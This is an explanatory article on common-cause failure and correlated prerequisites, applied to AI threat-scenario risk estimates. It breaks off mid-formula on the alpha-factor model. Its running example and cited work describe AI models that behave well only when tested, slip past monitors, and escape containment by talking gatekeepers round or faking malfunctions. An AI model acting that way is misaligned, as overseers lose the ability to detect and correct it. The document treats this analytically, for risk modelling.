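# Common-cause failure and correlated prerequisites in AI threat scenarios

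## What is a common-cause failure, and why does it matter for AI threat scenarios?

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more components because of one shared cause. The term comes from reliability engineering, which studies how often machines break down and how to prevent the damage. One standard method is redundancy. If a plant needs one pump, engineers install two or more, because they are unlikely to all fail on the same day. But a flood in the pump room or a mistake in the maintenance manual can disable all of them at once, so the spare pumps add much less safety than they would if the pumps failed independently.

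The same reasoning appears in AI threat scenarios, which are accounts of how an AI system could come to cause serious harm. Analysts often split a scenario into prerequisites, the conditions that must hold for the harm to happen. Each prerequisite may look unlikely, and multiplying their probabilities gives a very small number. Whether that number is credible depends on whether the prerequisites have causes in common. This matters in practice because regulators have started to ask for such estimates. The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act calls on the developers who sign it to model and estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but it does not define what those are, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026).

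### From a threat scenario to a fault tree

Take a simple scenario. A company deploys an AI model, and the model causes serious harm if four prerequisites all hold:

1. It has a goal its developers did not intend.
2. It recognises tests and behaves well in them.
3. It can carry out a long plan unaided.
4. Safeguards do not stop it.

Suppose each event has a marginal probability of 0.2, meaning the probability of that event considered alone, whether or not the others occur. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for real systems, and are round and equal to keep the arithmetic simple.

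An engineer would draw the scenario as a fault tree, a diagram that shows how simpler events combine through AND and OR gates to produce an unwanted outcome. Bell Labs introduced fault trees in the 1960s, according to *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (2023). Jackson and colleagues credit the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 with the first large-scale use of the method to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.

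In NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the analyst works backwards from the undesired event at the top of the diagram, called the top event, to its causes, and then to the causes of those causes. The analyst stops at the basic events, which are given probabilities and not broken down further. Where to stop is a matter of judgement. *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (2023) uses adequate resolution as the criterion, meaning that a basic event needs no more refinement for the purpose at hand.

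Gates connect the levels. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur, and the event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of them does. This scenario needs only one AND gate, with "the model causes serious harm" above it and the four prerequisites below. An analyst who wanted more detail could break down the fourth prerequisite. If the safeguards are an automatic monitor and a human reviewer, they fail to stop the model when the monitor misses the behaviour AND the reviewer misses it. The monitor might miss it because nobody had switched it on OR because the model found a way round it.

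So far this is pure logic, and no probability has entered. To get a number for the top event, the analyst has to know how the events below it go together, and the convenient assumption is independence. Two events A and B are independent if

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

Two events A and B are independent if learning that A has happened doesn't change the probability of B. If two pumps each fail with probability 0.01 and the failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.0001. The probability for an OR gate also depends on whether the failures are independent, since P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). For the two independent pumps, this is 0.0199. If the four prerequisites are independent, the probability that all of them hold is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 1 in 625. A shared cause can make that probability many times higher.

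An AND gate is drawn the same way whether or not its inputs are independent, so it is easy to multiply their probabilities without noticing that this assumes independence.

### Root cause and coupling factor

A relief valve opens when the pressure in a vessel climbs too high, so a vessel with two of them should be safe even if one sticks. *Guidelines on Modeling Common-Cause Failures in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (NUREG/CR-5485; Mosleh, Rasmuson and Marshall, 1998), a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, uses the example of two relief valves set wrongly by the same calibration procedure. Both valves may be in perfect mechanical order, but neither will open when it should.

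Engineers analyze such a failure in terms of its root cause and its coupling factor. The root cause is the most basic reason for the failure, the one whose correction would prevent a recurrence. Here it is the error in the procedure. The coupling factor is what exposes several components to the same cause, in this case the use of one procedure for both valves. Losing both valves required both the error and the shared procedure. If technicians had followed a separate, correct procedure for one valve, the vessel would have kept one working valve. Using the same procedure for both valves would also have done no harm if the procedure had been correct.

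The division matters because each part has its own repair. Someone can correct the error, but only after learning that it exists. Someone can also break the coupling, for instance by having a second crew set the second valve from separately written instructions, which gives some protection even against errors nobody has found yet. This takes extra work, and the second procedure adds another place to make a mistake, so a single faulty valve becomes somewhat more likely even though losing both becomes less likely.

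### The generators at Fukushima Daiichi

The flooding of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan on 11 March 2011 shows how extensively a single cause can disable redundant equipment. This account follows the first technical volume of *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

An earthquake cut the plant off from outside electricity. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and removing that heat takes power, so the plant's six units had thirteen emergency diesel generators, two for each unit and a third at Unit 6. Seawalls protected the site against tsunamis of up to 5.5 metres. The first wave arrived about 40 minutes after the earthquake and reached 4 or 5 metres, and the walls stopped it. About ten minutes later, a second wave reached 14 or 15 metres and went over them.

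The water wrecked the seawater pumps on the shoreline, which the water-cooled generators needed to keep running. It also damaged generators, power connections and switchgear inside the buildings, on the ground level and the floors below. Three of the thirteen generators, one each at Units 2, 4 and 6, were air-cooled, so losing the pumps did not directly affect them. The air-cooled generators of Units 2 and 4 appear to have escaped the flood, but the water ruined their switchgear in the basement of the same building. Only the air-cooled generator of Unit 6, on the first floor of a separate building on higher ground, kept supplying power. Units 1 to 5 lost all AC power.

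In the engineers' terms, the root cause was protection against a wave less than half as high as the one that came, and the coupling factor was location, because the equipment sat on low floors along the same shore. One could trace the root cause further back and ask why the plant's designers settled on 5.5 metres. The air-cooled generators did not share the other generators' dependence on seawater pumps, which removed one coupling. But at Units 2 and 4 another coupling remained in the basement, so the different design did not help.

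The earthquake that cut the outside power also caused the wave that disabled the generators. A calculation that treated "the grid fails" and "the generators fail" as independent events would therefore have been wrong, even if it had accounted for the generators' shared exposure to flooding. An invented figure shows how large the error from assuming independence can be. If each generator had one chance in a hundred of failing on demand, independently of the rest, the chance of losing twelve particular ones together would be 10 to the power of minus 24. The figure is that small because the calculation leaves out the wave, which could disable all twelve at once.

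### Fault trees for AI catastrophe

Analysts have already drawn AI threats in this form. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built a fault tree for one family of scenarios, in which an AI improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence, gains the means to dominate the world, and uses them to cause a catastrophe. Near the top of their tree stand six conditions, all of them necessary:

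- such a superintelligence is possible;
- people create the "seed" AI that starts the process;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Further down, the tree has OR gates, because a seed AI could be a new design or a copy of a human brain. It also has more AND gates, because copying a brain would require scanning it, translating the scan into digital form and running the result. Barrett and Baum put no probabilities into the tree, saying that doing so rigorously would take much more research.

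A year later, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) assigned probabilities to the same six conditions in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*. They wrote that because all the gates are AND gates, the probability of catastrophe is "simply the product of the six component probabilities". They offered their figures mainly as an illustration and set three of the six to 1, so only the other three affected the product. But an AND gate establishes only that all the conditions must hold, and multiplying their marginal probabilities also requires the conditions to be independent. The product would also be right if each figure were conditional on the earlier conditions holding, but experts would then have to estimate those conditional probabilities instead.

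The disagreement that Baum and colleagues set out to model shows why this matters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that an AI with bad values, once it is clever enough to see that people would reprogram it or shut it down, will behave well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks it more likely that such an AI would give itself away first, since keeping up lies is hard and the AI would probably misbehave before it had learned how to hide it. Baum and colleagues enter this dispute in the tree as two opinions about one number, the probability that containment fails. But the dispute is about how bad values and successful concealment go together, since an AI with good values has nothing to hide, and a single marginal probability can't represent that dependence. The first two prerequisites of the four-part scenario above will seldom hold in the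 same system if Goertzel is right, but will tend to arrive together if Bostrom is.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) remark in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between the probabilities of different events.

### When the basic events are successes

The engineers' methods do not carry over to AI unchanged. In a power plant, the basic events are mostly equipment failures, such as a pump not starting or a valve not opening. In the four-part scenario, recognising a test and carrying out a long plan are things the AI system does well. The fourth prerequisite looks like an ordinary equipment failure to the developers, but it may be a success for the AI. Barrett and Baum mention that an AI might escape containment by talking its gatekeepers into releasing it, or by pretending to malfunction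 so that they switch the containment off for a while. Only the first prerequisite, the unintended goal, is plainly a failure that involves no skill, and it is a failure of training.

The attack trees used in computer security are a precedent for drawing AI threat scenarios as trees. They resemble fault trees, except that the top event is an attacker's goal and the bottom events are the actions that achieve it rather than component failures. In a tree for an AI threat scenario, the top event is still the harm, but the bottom events include both actions and failures. Such a tree differs from what NASA calls a success tree, which is the logical complement of a fault tree and sets out the ways to prevent the top event.

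This reversal changes what an analyst should look for. The shared causes in a plant are things that have gone wrong, such as a flood or a bad procedure, but several successes of an AI system may share a cause that has gone right, such as a skill that the developers trained on purpose and that customers pay for. Training a more able model may therefore raise the probability of both the second and third prerequisites, whereas buying better pumps lowers the probability of every pump failure in the tree. The definition of a root cause also fits awkwardly, since correcting the cause could mean removing what makes the product useful. A more neutral term is shared trait, a property of an AI system, such as general capability or a learned goal, that makes several prerequisites more likely.

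Evidence is also harder to get. Jackson and colleagues point out that the classical methods assume analysts can identify the ways of failing in advance. That suits machines with well-understood parts, but large language models work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. The second prerequisite is an extreme case of such hidden failure. A pump works no better when it is being inspected, so its test record is fair evidence about its failures. But if a model recognises tests and behaves well in them, those tests will make the first prerequisite look rarer than it is.

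The two relief valves were separate objects, and the coupling factor between them was a shared procedure. Using a different procedure for each valve would have removed it. The first three prerequisites are all properties of one model produced by one course of training, so developers cannot separate them as engineers can often separate components in a plant. The prerequisites could still be independent, because properties of a single object can be, as height and eye colour more or less are in people. Researchers have to find out whether they are by studying how actual models behave.

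## How much does a shared cause change the probability of a scenario?

The four-part scenario came to 0.0016 on the assumption that its prerequisites, at 0.2 each, are independent. Two prerequisites are enough to show how dependence changes such a figure. For any events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + Cov(A, B).

The last term, the covariance, is defined as the difference between the true joint probability and the product, so the equation always holds. An analyst who only multiplies the two probabilities leaves this term out. It equals P(A) × [P(B given A) − P(B)], which is positive if B is more likely given A, negative if B is less likely given A, and zero if the two are independent. Suppose 20 per cent of models have an unintended goal (A), and 20 per cent of all models recognise tests and behave well in them (B), but 50 per cent of the models with an unintended goal do. The covariance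 is then 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and both prerequisites hold with probability 0.10 instead of 0.04.

People more often quote a correlation, which is the covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. A small correlation can greatly raise the joint probability when the events are rare. If two pumps each fail with probability 0.01, a correlation of 0.1 between the failures raises the chance of losing both from 0.0001 to about 0.0011, which is eleven times as high. For two prerequisites that each have probability 0.2, the same correlation raises the joint probability only from 0.04 to 0.056.

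An analyst who reports a correlation also needs to state how it was measured. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of two events with probabilities 0.29 and 0.22. If their ordinary (Pearson) correlation is 0.2, the probability that both occur is 0.101. If the 0.2 is instead a value on the Frank model's scale of dependence, that probability is 0.0695. The Pearson correlation between these two events must also lie between −0.339 and 0.831, and an analyst who enters −1 gets a joint probability below zero.

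### Bounds that hold under any dependence

Sometimes an analyst knows the marginal probabilities and nothing at all about how the events go together. The joint probability still has limits, called the Fréchet bounds after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who proved in 1935 that nobody can improve on them without further information. For two events with probabilities a and b, they are:

- for AND, at least max(0, a + b − 1) and at most min(a, b);
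- for OR, at least max(a, b) and at most min(1, a + b).

Two events cannot both happen more often than the rarer one does, so the upper limit for AND is the smaller of the two probabilities. The lower limit is above zero only when the probabilities add up to more than 1. If A has probability 0.8 and B has 0.7, the sum exceeds 1 by 0.5, so they must happen together at least half the time. The probability of "A or B" is smallest when the rarer event happens only alongside the other, and largest when the two overlap as little as possible.

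With more events, the upper limit for AND is still the smallest of the probabilities, and the upper limit for OR is still their sum, capped at 1. For the four prerequisites at 0.2, the probability that all hold can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, and the probability that at least one holds can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.0016, so the upper limit for AND is 125 times that product.

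When two events are rare, dependence between them can change the probability that both occur by a much larger factor than the probability that at least one occurs. In an example from Ferson and colleagues, the events have probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002. The probability of at least one must then be between 0.002 and 0.003, so ignoring dependence causes little error. The probability of both can be anywhere from 0 to 0.001. Assuming independence gives 0.000002, which is 500 times smaller than the upper limit.

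Knowing only the sign of the dependence narrows the range of possible probabilities. Suppose two events with probabilities a and b can only be positively dependent, perhaps because they share a manufacturer and a repair history. The probability that both occur then lies between ab, the value under independence, and min(a, b). The probability that at least one occurs lies between max(a, b) and the value under independence, a + b − ab. Assuming independence therefore gives the lowest possible probability that both occur, although analysts tend to treat it as a neutral starting point.

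These bounds are safe but often too wide to act on. To estimate where a scenario falls within them, the analyst has to include the source of the dependence in the calculation.

### One trait behind four prerequisites

Let T be a shared trait: the model is broadly capable and pursues goals strongly. Suppose T has probability 0.25. With T, each of the four prerequisites has probability 0.7, and without T each has probability 1/30. These figures are again invented, and they leave every marginal probability where it was:

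0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 1/30 = 0.175 + 0.025 = 0.2.

An expert who looked at any one prerequisite alone would still answer 0.2, and would be right. Now suppose also that the prerequisites are independent among models that have T, and independent among models that lack it. Multiplication is then valid inside each group, and the analyst weights the two results by the size of the groups:

P(all four) = 0.25 × 0.7⁴ + 0.75 × (1/30)⁴ ≈ 0.060.

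That is about 1 in 17, compared with 1 in 625 if the prerequisites were independent. Nearly all of that probability comes from the models with T, since the models without it contribute less than one part in a million.

For OR it is easiest to work out the probability that none of the prerequisites holds and subtract it from 1:

P(at least one) = 1 − [0.25 × 0.3⁴ + 0.75 × (29/30)⁴] ≈ 0.34.

Under independence, the figure is 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59. The same trait has made the AND probability about 37 times higher and cut the OR probability by two fifths. The gap widens with each prerequisite:

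| Prerequisites counted | All hold, if independent | All hold, with the trait | At least one holds, if independent | At least one holds, with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.123 | 0.36 | 0.277 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.086 | 0.488 | 0.316 |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 0.060 | 0.590 | 0.343 |

One trait can push the two columns in opposite directions because it changes how the prerequisites are spread over models without changing the average number per model. That average is the sum of the four marginal probabilities, which is 0.8 with or without the trait. The trait concentrates the prerequisites in a few models that have most of them and leaves a larger number of models with none.

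An observer who has not yet checked any prerequisites gives T a probability of 0.25. Finding that the model has an unintended goal raises this to 0.875, and the next prerequisite, whose probability started at 0.2, becomes more likely than not. Once the observer has found two prerequisites, T is nearly certain, and each further one multiplies the scenario's probability by about 0.7 instead of 0.2.

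A weaker trait would change the probabilities less. The trait above makes each prerequisite 21 times as likely. If each prerequisite instead had probability 0.35 with T and 0.15 without it, the marginal probability would still be 0.2, but the correlation between any two prerequisites would be below 0.05. All four would hold with probability 0.0041, about two and a half times the independent figure. The OR probability would fall only from 0.59 under independence to 0.56. A shared cause can therefore require a modest correction or change the probability by more than a factor of ten, and an analyst can only determine which from evidence about how strongly the trait affects each prerequisite.

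Touzet and colleagues sketch a system in which regulators require developers to model the dependencies in their scenarios, and then compare the results with a preset risk threshold. If that threshold were 1 in 100, the four-part scenario would pass if its parts were treated as independent and fail if the strong trait were included, even though the four estimates were the same.

### Why multiplication works again once the trait is known

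The calculation relied on conditional independence, meaning that events that are dependent overall become independent once some further fact is known. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach used this property to identify common causes in *The Direction of Time* (1956). He argued that if two kinds of event coincide more often than chance would explain, and neither causes the other, one should look for an earlier cause of both. The two should be independent when that cause is known to be present, and also when it is known to be absent. Philosophers say that the cause "screens off" its effects from one another.

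The two relief valves set by one calibration procedure show why this is plausible. An inspector who finds that one valve will not open has reason to worry about the other, because the stuck valve is evidence of an error in the procedure. But if the inspector has already read the procedure and found it correct, the valve must have stuck for a separate reason, such as a speck of dirt, and its failure is no reason to worry about the other. One valve's failure is evidence about the other only because it is evidence about the procedure, which the inspector already knows is correct.

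For a trait that is either present or absent, and that screens off its effects, the covariance has a simple form:

Cov(A, B) = P(T) × (1 − P(T)) × (change in P(A) due to T) × (change in P(B) due to T).

In the running example, each change is 0.7 − 1/30 = 2/3, so the covariance is 0.25 × 0.75 × 2/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.083. The covariance is zero, and the shared cause is harmless, if T is certain to be present or absent, or if it has no effect on one of the two prerequisites.

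Screening off can fail in practice, most simply when the analyst has described the cause too coarsely. "Broadly capable" covers a wide range of ability. Suppose that half the models with T are extremely capable and have each prerequisite with probability 0.9, while the other half have each with probability 0.5. The average is still 0.7, but all four prerequisites now hold with probability 0.090 instead of 0.060, because capability still varies within the group and affects all four. The analyst may also have missed another shared cause, and sometimes one prerequisite directly helps to bring about another. For example, a model that recognises when people are testing it may use the same knowledge to tell when a monitor is switched off. Its ability to recognise tests would then still affect its chance of getting past the safeguards, even if we already knew it had T.

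Checking prerequisites in pairs does not always reveal dependence among them. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, any two of these three events are independent: the first coin lands heads, the second lands heads, and the two coins match. But the probability of all three is 1/4, not the 1/8 that full independence would give, because the coins always match when both land heads.

### "Many conditions" and "many routes"

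The directions of error in the running example, too low for AND and too high for OR, hold far more generally. Esary, Proschan and Walkup, at Boeing's research laboratories, proved this in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application* (1966), and the general theory appeared in *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967). The result requires the events to be "associated", a strict form of positive dependence. Events are associated if the covariance is never negative between any two scores that never go down when one more of the events occurs.

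The result for AND then takes two lines. Let one score be 1 if the first event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and let the other be 1 if all the remaining events occur. Since their covariance is not negative, the probability of all the events together is at least the probability of the first times the probability of all the rest. Repeating the step for the second event, then the third, leaves the plain product on the right-hand side:

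P(all occur) ≥ P(A₁) × P(A₂) × … × P(Aₙ).

If the events are associated, their non-occurrences are too. By the same argument, the probability that none of the events occurs is at least the product of their separate probabilities of not occurring. The probability that at least one occurs is therefore no higher than it would be if the events were independent.

An analyst rarely has to test every pair of scores. Esary and colleagues also show that independent variables are associated, and that quantities which never fall when associated variables rise are associated too. So if several independent traits lie behind a scenario and none of them lowers any prerequisite, the inequalities apply, however many traits there are and however unequal their effects.

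The Boeing group wanted these inequalities for systems that fail if any one of several critical sets of components fails. One component often belongs to more than one set, so the sets are dependent even if the components are not. Treating the sets as independent understates the chance that they all survive, so the estimate of reliability errs on the safe side. But treating backup pumps as independent when they share a cause of failure overstates reliability.

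Both directions matter in debates about AI. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a model conjunctive if disaster needs several conditions and disjunctive if any one of several is enough. It cites Joseph Carlsmith's account of power-seeking AI, which has six necessary conditions, as conjunctive and Nate Soares's account as disjunctive.

Sceptics often argue that a conjunctive AI catastrophe scenario has many parts, any of which could fail, and that adding parts can never make it more probable. This is true however the parts depend on each other, and it is a useful reminder because vivid detail can make a scenario seem more believable than its separate steps warrant. The argument is weaker on how fast the probability falls, which depends on how the prerequisites are related. If ten prerequisites each have a probability of 0.2, the chance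 that all of them hold is about one in ten million if they are independent, but about 1 in 140 if the strong trait is behind all ten.

*Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) is partly a reply to that sceptical argument. Sotala agrees with critics that the standard takeover story includes many specific details, but answers that it is only one of many paths, of the form "A or B or C could happen". An AI might do great damage through biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation. It might escape, its makers might release it for profit or out of misplaced confidence, or it might stay formally confined while people follow its advice on everything. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) uses the same form of argument for a narrower claim, that AI with human-level skill in science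 and engineering could quickly outperform people. It lists many advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, any one of which would be enough.

Part of this argument also holds whether or not the routes are independent. Adding a route never makes catastrophe less likely, and refuting one scenario does not refute the others. The weak point is how fast the probability rises as routes are added. If ten routes are independent and each has a 0.2 probability of being open, the probability that at least one is open is 0.89. With the strong trait behind all ten, it is 0.47, because the trait is absent in most cases and nearly all the routes are then closed. Neither Sotala nor MIRI multiplies probabilities as if the routes were independent, so the error is made by readers who count the routes and conclude that one of them must work.

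Routes with separate causes add more to the total probability than variations on one route. Of the routes Sotala lists, biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation could all draw on one general ability, so the third may add little to the first two. A criminal group releasing an AI on purpose has a largely separate cause, because it depends on what people want and hardly at all on the AI's skill at escaping.

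Most realistic trees mix the two forms, so the errors from assuming independence can offset each other. Suppose harm follows if A and B both hold or if C holds, and each has probability 0.2. The probability of harm is 0.232 under independence and 0.238 with the strong trait behind all three. The shared cause makes A and B more likely to hold together, but it also makes C more likely to hold when they do, and C alone is enough for harm.

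### When a trait raises one prerequisite and lowers another

The inequalities depend on the shared trait pushing the probabilities of all the prerequisites in the same direction, which it may not do. Ferson and colleagues give the example of two redundant safety systems, one of which always starts first in response to a particular kind of stimulus. If operation wears a system out, the first system's use spares the second, so the two are less likely to fail together than if their failures were independent. Goertzel's view that an AI with bad values would probably give itself away is also a claim of negative dependence, in this case between having bad values and going undetected.

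Safeguards might behave like this as well. Developers who know that a model is very capable may watch it more closely, so the trait that lets the model carry out a long plan may also make the safeguards less likely to miss it. Say the safeguards fail with probability 0.02 when T is present and 0.26 when it is absent, which is again 0.2 overall. The model can carry out a long plan and the safeguards fail with probability

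0.25 × 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.75 × 1/30 × 0.26 = 0.010,

a quarter of the 0.04 that independence gives. At least one of the two holds with probability 0.39, slightly above the independent 0.36. Both errors have changed direction.

Suppose the other three prerequisites keep their earlier probabilities of 0.7 with T and 1/30 without. The probability that all four hold is then 0.0017, close to the 0.0016 that an analyst would get by assuming independence, even though every prerequisite depends strongly on T. This happens because T makes one prerequisite less likely, which cancels the effect of making the other three more likely. A shared cause therefore isn't enough to show that multiplying the individual probabilities gives too low a result. That depends on whether the cause raises or lowers the probability of each prerequisite, and by how much.

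Still, a single trait that affects three or more prerequisites cannot make every pair negatively dependent. It makes each prerequisite either more likely or less likely, and any two that it shifts in the same direction are positively dependent. Among any three, at least two must shift in the same direction. Negative dependence between every pair usually needs a different mechanism, such as a limited supply. *Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications*, by Joag-Dev and Proschan, applies its theory to sampling without replacement, where each item one person draws leaves fewer for the rest. An AI dividing a fixed amount of computing power between two plans would face a similar constraint.

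### When the estimates share an uncertainty

Two pumps can be physically independent and still cause trouble for anyone who multiplies. Suppose they are the same model, each fails on demand with the same probability p, and nothing links the failures. Anyone who knew p would correctly calculate the chance of losing both as p². But the analyst doesn't know p, and has to average over the values it might have. The average of a square is larger than the square of the average:

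E[p²] = E[p]² + Var(p).

Here E is the average over the analyst's uncertainty about p, and the variance, Var(p), measures how wide that uncertainty is. If the analyst thinks p is either 0.001 or 0.019, with equal odds, the average is 0.01, and squaring it gives 0.0001. The correct figure is the average of p², which is (0.001² + 0.019²) / 2 = 0.000181, or 1.8 times as high. Engineers call this state-of-knowledge correlation. In *Model Sensitivity Analysis for the Effect of State-of-Knowledge Correlation*, Song and Kim (2023) trace it to *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations*, a 1981 paper by George Apostolakis and Stanley Kaplan.

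This correlation arises in nuclear plants because good components seldom fail. To get enough data, analysts pool the records of similar components, then use one uncertain estimate for several parts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warns in its guidance that leaving out the correlation makes the estimated average risk too low and the uncertainty around it too small. Analysts also discard combinations of failures whose calculated frequency falls below a cut-off, so they may drop a combination from the model because they have underestimated its frequency.

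The correction grows quickly as the number of components increases and as the failure rate becomes more uncertain. Song and Kim derive it for two common distributions of the failure rate, the lognormal and the gamma. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. If the rate's 95th percentile is five times its median, the lognormal correction is about 2.6 for two components and about 310 for four. A gamma distribution with the same mean and variance also gives 2.6 for two components, but only about 64 for four. Song and Kim prove that the lognormal correction is never smaller than the gamma correction. An analyst with little data has no firm basis for choosing between the distributions, yet the choice can change the correction for four components nearly fivefold.

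For AI prerequisites, the shared uncertainty could be how fast capabilities will grow, or whether a particular expert is too optimistic about every prerequisite. Suppose the four probabilities are all 0.1 if the expert's optimistic picture is right and all 0.3 if it is wrong, and the two cases are equally likely. Each probability averages 0.2, and multiplying the averages gives 0.0016, but the average of the product is 0.0041. This increase comes from the shared uncertainty alone, before counting any real link between the prerequisites.

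In both cases the calculation averages over something unknown, but evidence affects the two kinds of dependence differently. As records from the pumps accumulate, the uncertainty about p falls and the variance term shrinks towards zero. More records don't stop a flood from reaching both pumps, and the engineers' beta factor measures that physical link.

A catastrophe that could happen only once leaves no such run of records. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) therefore extends its definition of risk to include uncertainty, alongside what can happen, how likely it is and what the consequences are. The 0.25 for T could mean that a quarter of such models have the trait and nobody can tell which, or that all such models are alike and nobody knows whether they have it. For someone deciding today whether to deploy one model, the probability of the four-part scenario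 is 0.060 either way.

The distinction matters only if evidence can arrive before the decision. If all such models are alike, a reliable study of one would move the estimate for every model to either 0.24 or about one in 800,000. If the trait varies from model to model, the study would move only that model's estimate, and the others would stay at 0.060.

A shared cause also matters when any one of many deployments could cause the catastrophe. If ten models each have a 0.060 chance of causing it, and the trait varies independently among them, the chance that at least one does so is 0.46. If either all ten have the trait or none does, the chance falls to 0.23, because there is a three in four chance that no model has the trait, and models without it pose almost no danger.

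## How do reliability engineers put a number on common-cause failure?

The figures for the shared trait T were illustrative, not based on data. Nuclear engineers had the same problem in the 1970s. They knew that one cause could disable several backup pumps, but regulators wanted to know how often this would happen. Most of the methods the engineers developed express the answer as a ratio, such as the fraction of a pump's failures whose cause also disables neighbouring pumps, and estimate it from records of past failures.

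### From a square root to the beta factor

The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400, 1975) estimated the probability of joint failure by taking the geometric mean of two limits, one assuming that the components fail independently and the other that they always fail together. If two pumps each fail with probability 0.01, the chance of losing both is 0.0001 under the first assumption and 0.01 under the second. The geometric mean is the square root of the product of these two probabilities, √(0.0001 × 0.01) = 0.001.

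For any positively dependent pair, the true value lies between those limits, but there is no reason to expect it to be their geometric mean. In this simple form, the formula gives the same answer for two identical pumps in one room as for two pumps of different makes in separate buildings, if all the pumps are equally reliable. Stott, Britton and colleagues, engineers at NASA and one of its contractors, report in their critique *Common Cause Failure Modeling* that Joel Yellin of the Rand Corporation called the validity of the study's procedure "extremely weak".

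The engineer Karl Fleming introduced the beta factor in the same year. More elaborate models followed. In 1988 the NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of the US power companies, collected them in a joint guide, NUREG/CR-4780. NUREG/CR-5485, the 1998 guide that describes the two relief valves, updated it. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the agency's analysts, still covers the beta factor and two of its successors.

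### Two pumps and a floor

Let Q be the probability that one pump fails, for whatever reason. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of Q that comes from causes which fail the whole group. So βQ is the probability of a shared failure, and (1 − β)Q is the probability that the pump fails for a reason of its own. A group of m pumps is lost if the shared cause strikes or if every pump fails separately:

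P(all m fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]ᵐ.

The sum slightly overcounts because both things could happen at once, but that is rare enough to ignore. With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, two pumps fail together with probability 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108. That is about eleven times the 0.0001 we would get if the pumps failed independently, even though only a tenth of each pump's failures have a shared cause.

| Pumps | All fail, if independent | All fail, with β = 0.1 |
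|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00100 |

If the pumps failed independently, each extra pump would make total failure a hundred times less likely. With the shared cause, the third pump lowers the probability by about 7 per cent and the fourth by less than a tenth of one per cent. An extra pump shrinks only the second term of the formula, the chance that every pump fails separately, which is already small with two pumps. The first term, βQ = 0.001, does not depend on the number of pumps, so the probability of losing them all stays above 0.001 however many the plant has.

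The floor can be lowered only by reducing β or Q. If the plant could halve β to 0.05, perhaps by giving the two pumps separate maintenance crews, the joint probability would fall to about 0.00059, which no number of extra pumps could achieve. Making each pump more reliable also helps, but it increases the ratio of the true joint probability to the one calculated by assuming independence. Two pumps that each fail with probability 0.001 would fail together once in a million demands if they were independent, but about a hundred times as often if β is still 0.1.

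When failures are rare, β is close to the ordinary correlation between the two pumps' failures. That correlation is 0.099 here, so the result nearly matches the earlier figure for a correlation of 0.1.

### When a shared cause spares some of the group

The beta-factor model cannot represent a shared cause that disables only two of three pumps. To include such causes, analysts replace the basic event "pump A fails" in the fault tree with an OR gate covering four cases: A fails alone, A and B fail from a shared cause, A and C fail from a shared cause, or all three do. Each shared failure is now a basic event, so analysts can again treat the basic events as independent.

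If the pumps are alike, three probabilities describe how the group fails: Q₁ that a particular pump fails independently, Q₂ that a particular pair fails from a shared cause, and Q₃ that all three do. Stott and colleagues derive that a plant that needs two of its three pumps loses the function with probability about 3Q₁² + 3Q₂ + Q₃. The Qs still have to be estimated from data.

The multiple Greek letter model adds a parameter for each further pump. Beta now covers causes that fail at least one other pump, and gamma (γ) is the probability that such a cause fails a third as well. For three pumps,

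Q₃ = βγQ.

If Q is still 0.01, β is still 0.1 and γ is 0.3, a shared cause fails all three pumps with probability 0.0003. The total chance of losing all three, including mixtures of shared and separate failures, is about 0.00031. The beta-factor model gives 0.00100 because it in effect sets γ to 1, so it overestimates the risk when one working pump is enough. It underestimates the risk when the plant needs two working pumps, because it leaves out shared failures of exactly two pumps. In that case, the chance of losing the function is 0.0012 under the beta-factor model and 0.0016 under the Greek letter model.

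The alpha-factor model counts events instead of failed pumps. Each alpha factor is the fraction of failure events in which exactly k components of the group fail:

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ),

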